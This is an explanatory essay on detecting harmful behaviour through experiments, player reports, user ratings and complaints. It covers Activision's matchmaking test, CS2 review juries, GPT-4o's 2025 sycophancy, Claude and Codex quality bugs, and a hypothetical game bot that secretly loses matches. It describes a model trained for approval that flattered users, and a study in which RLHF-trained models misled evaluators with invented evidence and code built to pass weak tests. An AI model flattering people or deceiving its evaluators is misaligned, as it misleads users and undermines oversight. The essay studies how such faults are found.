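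A low number of reports therefore doesn't show that a match was fine. Filing a report can also be a nuisance, as it was in the small French report-form experiment. A company could estimate how many problems go unreported by asking a random sample of players, including winners, about their last match.

### Activision's matchmaking test

A company can also detect harm without asking players. Activision's *Matchmaking Series* (2024) describes a test in the shooter *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III*, where Activision normally tries to match players of similar skill. In early 2024, it loosened this rule for half of the game's North American players and kept it for the rest. Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024) reports that the company did not tell players about the test.

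After a month, Activision divided the players into ten groups by skill. In nine of the groups, fewer people came back within 14 days than in the matching control group. The most skilled tenth returned more often. Players in eight of the groups were also more likely to quit during a match, and lopsided results became more common for everyone.

In Activision's Call of Duty experiment, average play fell in groups that made up 90% of players. PC Gamer's *Activision secretly experimented on 50% of Call of Duty players* (2024) misreported this as over 90% of the affected players playing less, but most individuals may have played exactly as much as before. 80 Level's *Activision's Call of Duty Experiment Shows How Skill Difference Makes Players Quit* put the largest effect at 1.75%, among the least skilled 30%. Activision acknowledged that the effect "may appear small" but argued that it would compound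 as weaker players left and average players became the new weakest.

An effect this small is detectable only in a very large test. Suppose 60% of players normally return and a change reduces that by 1.75%, to about 59%. Random variation would be about twice the size of the effect with 1,000 players in each half of the test, but about a fifth of its size with 100,000 in each half.

The test did not require players to know what had changed. Some *Call of Duty* players had long complained that matching by skill made every game exhausting. A company that listened only to them might have loosened the rule for everyone, which the test suggests would have made the game worse for most people. The complaints may still have been accurate about those players' own experience, since the best players did seem to benefit from looser matching. Activision also tried tighter matching, according to its summary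 for players (Call of Duty, 2024), and 90% of players quit fewer matches, but the company did not adopt the change because the most skilled players had a worse time.

Activision had an interest in defending a system that many players disliked, and it published charts rather than the underlying data. Friends assigned to different groups in a test like this can also end up in the same match, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, random assignment makes the test much better evidence of the change's effect than a count of complaints.

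The company that runs Juno could do something similar by putting Juno into randomly chosen matches and a well-behaved bot into others. If players quit more often or returned less often after playing with Juno, the company would know that something about Juno was the cause, even if every player blamed Raj. It would then have to look at recordings to find out what Juno was doing wrong. This method doesn't help when an outsider has planted the agent, because the company can't control where it appears.

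Return rates can also be high when an agent is making the game worse. In INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing*, researchers who modelled matchmaking caution that "fairness and engagement are not always the same thing". When matches are even, many people lose half the time, and a few losses in a row can drive them away. A bot that secretly let people win might therefore keep them playing while making the competition meaningless.

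### Player juries in 2025 and 2026

Valve removed Overwatch from *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* in March 2023 and replaced the game with *Counter-Strike 2* that September. The new game came with VAC Live, a later version of VACNet that can cancel a match as soon as it detects a cheater.

GGRecon's *What does Overwatch mean in CS2?* reports that Valve added Overwatch to the new game in April 2024. It apparently did not stay generally available, because Понікарчик (2026), in *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2*, describes an August 2026 update as bringing it back. In this version, a limited number of players can review suspicious moments, and Valve uses their verdicts to train VACNet rather than to act directly on the suspect. Hawk Live's *CS2 updated its anti-cheat and ban system* reports that the game has begun to attribute some bans to VACNet. In 2018, people decided the cases that the software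 chose, but now they supply examples for it, and it appears to make at least some of the decisions.

This is faster, but a fault in the software can affect every player who triggers it, whereas a jury that misreads a recording harms one. PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026) notes that Valve reversed a small number of wrong bans in December 2025. A month later, a much larger group of players, including a co-creator of a newly added map, said they had also been banned unfairly. It is unclear how many of them were innocent, or whether VACNet was responsible in either case.

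The reviewers' questions have changed too. PCGURU's *Még mindig nem CS:GO a CS2, de már az Overwatchot visszakaptuk* (2026) says that they answer four questions about short scenes the system has picked, and look for aiming help, the ability to see through walls, automated jumping and signs that the player is a bot. The list does not include griefing, the old charge that covered deliberately losing. A reviewer who watched Juno could say that it looked like a bot but would have no obvious way to say that it was losing matches for its team.

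## User ratings and complaints about ChatGPT and Claude in 2025

Game companies use player reports mainly to find misbehaving people, but AI companies collect similar feedback about their own models. Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, send a report, or complain in public. They know they are talking to an AI, and there is no other participant to blame, so it should be easier for them than for Juno's teammates to tell when the AI is making the experience worse.

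In April 2025, favorable user ratings encouraged OpenAI to release a faulty model. That August, Anthropic received complaints about a real fault for weeks before the company worked out what was wrong.

### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

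OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover, for example, whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

The weight given to each signal can decide which answer wins. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If quality counts for 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training will favour flattery even though quality still counts for more than approval.

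OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings probably added to the flattery, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. But OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### Why the trial with users looked good

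Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and compared it with the existing version on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, and how much people used ChatGPT. The users seemed to like the new model, and it also did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, experienced model designers who talk to each new model at length before launch, were less happy. Some said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly named flattery as the problem. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but the company's pre-release checks did not test for it.

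OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a vague unease, and it chose the numbers. It later called this "the wrong call".

Training had pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, so a good thumbs-up score in the trial could simply mean that the training had worked. To find out whether the answers had also improved, OpenAI needed a measure it had not used in training.

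User ratings are an especially poor way to detect faults that users like. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 5% of honest answers and 3% of flattering ones. If we treat a thumbs-down as flagging an answer as flattery, the hit rate is 3% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, so d′ is about −0.24. The ratings would mislead anyone using them to detect flattery, because the flattering model would look better than the honest one. Collecting more ratings would only make OpenAI more confident in that wrong conclusion.

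This could happen even if people recognised the flattery, since they might enjoy it anyway. A thumbs-up also rates only one answer, and a compliment that is pleasant the first time may grate by the tenth, when the user realises that every idea gets the same praise. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery, but some may never tire of it, and someone who acts on bad advice may not blame the chatbot for the result.

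### How complaints succeeded where ratings failed

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and watched early usage and feedback over the weekend. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model was obsequious. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

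OpenAI mentions user feedback as only one of the signals it watched that weekend, so it's unclear how much the complaints contributed. But they could reveal a problem that the ratings had hidden. Suppose that, out of 1,000 users, 300 like the flattering answers slightly more and 30 can't stand them. The average rating may well rise, yet the company could receive 30 complaints that explain what is wrong. The full release also reached far more people than the trial, so it would have produced more complaints even if the same share of users objected.

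### An earlier experiment on training for approval

Researchers had already tried to measure what happens when training rewards human approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) using language models that were small even then. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program.

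The training used automatic substitutes for human approval. The reading task used two reward models, programs that learn to predict people's judgments. One learned from evaluations of similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, the training rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people checking code tended to write only a few simple tests.

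Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether the model produced an output before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
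|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more correct. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they were still trying. The trained models made up more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

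The result is much less secure than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the reading passages drastically during training. In 86–88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the right answer from the remaining text. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it could reward arguments only for sounding good.

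Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reading set-ups with the full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on several details of the set-up.

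Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, so they haven't shown that people would have judged the corrected models accurately. The original experiment's first author defended leaving out the passages by saying that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help in checking the arguments. The defence is somewhat more reasonable outside the laboratory, where users often rate answers that they can't check. But a company training a model would normally try to give it enough information to be right.

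Chandna and colleagues agreed that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people, and wrote that this had already happened in real products trained on feedback from users rather than from hired evaluators. The GPT-4o update fits that description. It is probably better evidence about ordinary users than the experiment was, though OpenAI gave no figures for how much the flattery increased.

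### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Few people could have enjoyed the faults in Claude a few months later. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced them to the systems that run the model:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally produced words that didn't belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or obvious errors in code.
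- Also in late August, new code exposed an old bug that sometimes made Claude discard the most likely next word.

The Decoder (2025) found user complaints ranging from general statements that Claude "has gotten much worse" to detailed bug reports. One Reddit user wrote that Claude had become "significantly dumber" and had ignored its own plan.

At first, the complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. The routing fault affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Suppose users normally give a thumbs-down to 2% of answers, but to 10% of answers from the wrong server. The overall rate would rise only from 2% to 2.06%. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. In the same example, the thumbs-down rate would then be about 3.3%, which is far easier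 to notice.

The harm was also unevenly spread. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Their follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. Customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google rarely encountered the routing fault.

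Anthropic also had some reason to doubt the complaints. The Decoder reported that in 2024 users said Claude 3.5 Sonnet was getting worse, but Anthropic found no widespread problem and said it had not changed the model. In the blog post *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) thought the new incident notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Even when a model has not changed, a user can easily get several bad answers in a row or start giving it harder work.

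Some users in 2025 suspected that Anthropic was deliberately making Claude worse to save computing power. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company's denial that it ever reduces model quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't easily check this denial, but the three bugs explain a decline without that motive. If Anthropic is right, these users noticed a real decline but blamed the wrong cause, as Owen did when he blamed Raj.

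### How Anthropic found the causes

Anthropic's tests did not detect the problem that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes a test correctly. The bug that discarded likely words was also erratic, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Privacy rules made examples harder to find by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

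Anthropic knew by late August that complaints were rising, but it had no good way to connect them with particular changes to its systems. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers did not immediately suspect a server change they had made that day, because it was routine.

The most useful reports described a specific change, gave an example or revealed a pattern across different uses. A complaint that Claude seems stupid today may reflect bad luck or a vague question, but neither explains a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

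User reports also helped Anthropic find out which models had the word-discarding bug. It first found the bug in Haiku 3.5, a small model, and undid the change there on 4 September. It then noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same bug, and undid the change there on 12 September. Those complaints would have been hard to interpret if the engineers hadn't already known about the bug.

### Complaints about coding agents in late 2025 and 2026

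OpenAI soon had a similar problem with Codex, its coding agent. In autumn 2025, more and more users said Codex was getting worse, although neither OpenAI's staff nor its main product statistics indicated a clear decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the company redesigned its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. The engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

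OpenAI found no single large fault in Codex. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the company removed it. Codex also became less accurate when it had to summarise a long conversation several times to make room for more. A bug made it switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

Some complaints described a real problem but were misleading about its cause. Users said that tasks were taking much longer, although OpenAI's measurements showed that its systems had become faster. In a few of the reported conversations, users waited longer because Codex was retrying a step and allowing more time on each attempt.

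In spring 2026, Anthropic received another run of complaints, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identified three causes. On 4 March, the company had reduced how long Claude thought by default because users had complained that long waits sometimes made the program seem frozen. Users then complained that Claude felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Both complaints were reasonable, but neither showed how much speed users would give up for better answers.

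On 26 March, a bug began repeatedly deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Users noticed that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive. Others complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly, which Anthropic believes was caused by the same bug. The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction to write less, which lowered the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic removed it four days later, after broader tests showed a 3% drop on one of them.

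Staff had used the software throughout, but some had a different version from the public one, and unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible. It also had Claude review the code that introduced the bug. Opus 4.7 found the mistake when it had access to all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not find it. AI reviewers may therefore catch some of these faults before users encounter them.

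LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) says that users had assumed they were causing the problem, and argues that they needed information during the incident rather than weeks later. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic rejected the charge of not being open and pointed to its published explanation. An early warning would have spared some users from blaming themselves. But it would probably also have led people to blame the known fault for every bad answer, much as viewers warned about deepfakes called genuine videos fake. That would have made later reports harder to interpret.

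Public complaints can influence one another even without an announcement. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, one user reports fairly specific changes, such as the model no longer working on a problem for as long as it used to. Others reply that they have the same problem, or simply write "Same feeling to me". They may have noticed the change independently or started looking for it after reading the first post, so an engineer would learn more from one conversation that can be rerun than from a dozen such replies.

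### When each kind of feedback helps

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it would block a release over behaviour such as flattery or deception even if the trial with users looked good. It also promised to test for flattery, give more weight to expert impressions, and offer an optional early trial to people willing to give detailed feedback. After the 2026 incident, Anthropic promised to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, test every change to its standing instructions more broadly, and release risky changes gradually. Both companies still ask users for reports.

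| Feedback | Most useful for | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Common faults that annoy the user | Faults that please the user or affect very few answers |
| Complaints | Rare or unexpected faults, especially with an example attached | Faults that users don't notice or put down to their own mistakes |
| Expert impressions | Changes in manner that no test covers, before release | Rare faults, and faults absent from the version the experts use |

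The case for trusting expert impressions relies heavily on one success, when OpenAI's testers were right to be uneasy about GPT-4o. It is unclear how often testers have felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine, and without that false-alarm rate, their d′ is unknown. A sensible response to their unease would be to delay the release and design a test for whatever seems wrong, which is far less drastic than abandoning the model.

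### What changes when several people are present

Approval becomes a worse guide when one person gives the rating and the harm falls on others. If the company trained Juno on thumbs-up ratings from its teammates, Juno might learn to praise them and bring them ammunition while nobody guarded the flag. Each teammate might like Juno and still lose the match. In the group chats, too, satisfaction scores only weakly reflected harm that people clearly felt in other ways.

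Flattery may also be easier to spot in a group. Someone who sees an agent praise two people's contradictory plans has evidence that neither person would have in a private conversation. These incidents can't show how often bystanders would notice the flattery or point it out, because each user was alone with the assistant.

People in a group can also blame one another, but the method engineers used to trace the Codex complaints should still work. The company that runs Juno could attach the match recording, the server and Juno's software version to every report, including reports against human teammates. If a faulty version of Juno appeared in 1% of matches, the total number of reports would hardly change. But if players reported someone three times as often in those matches as in similar matches with other versions, the company would have reason to investigate that version.
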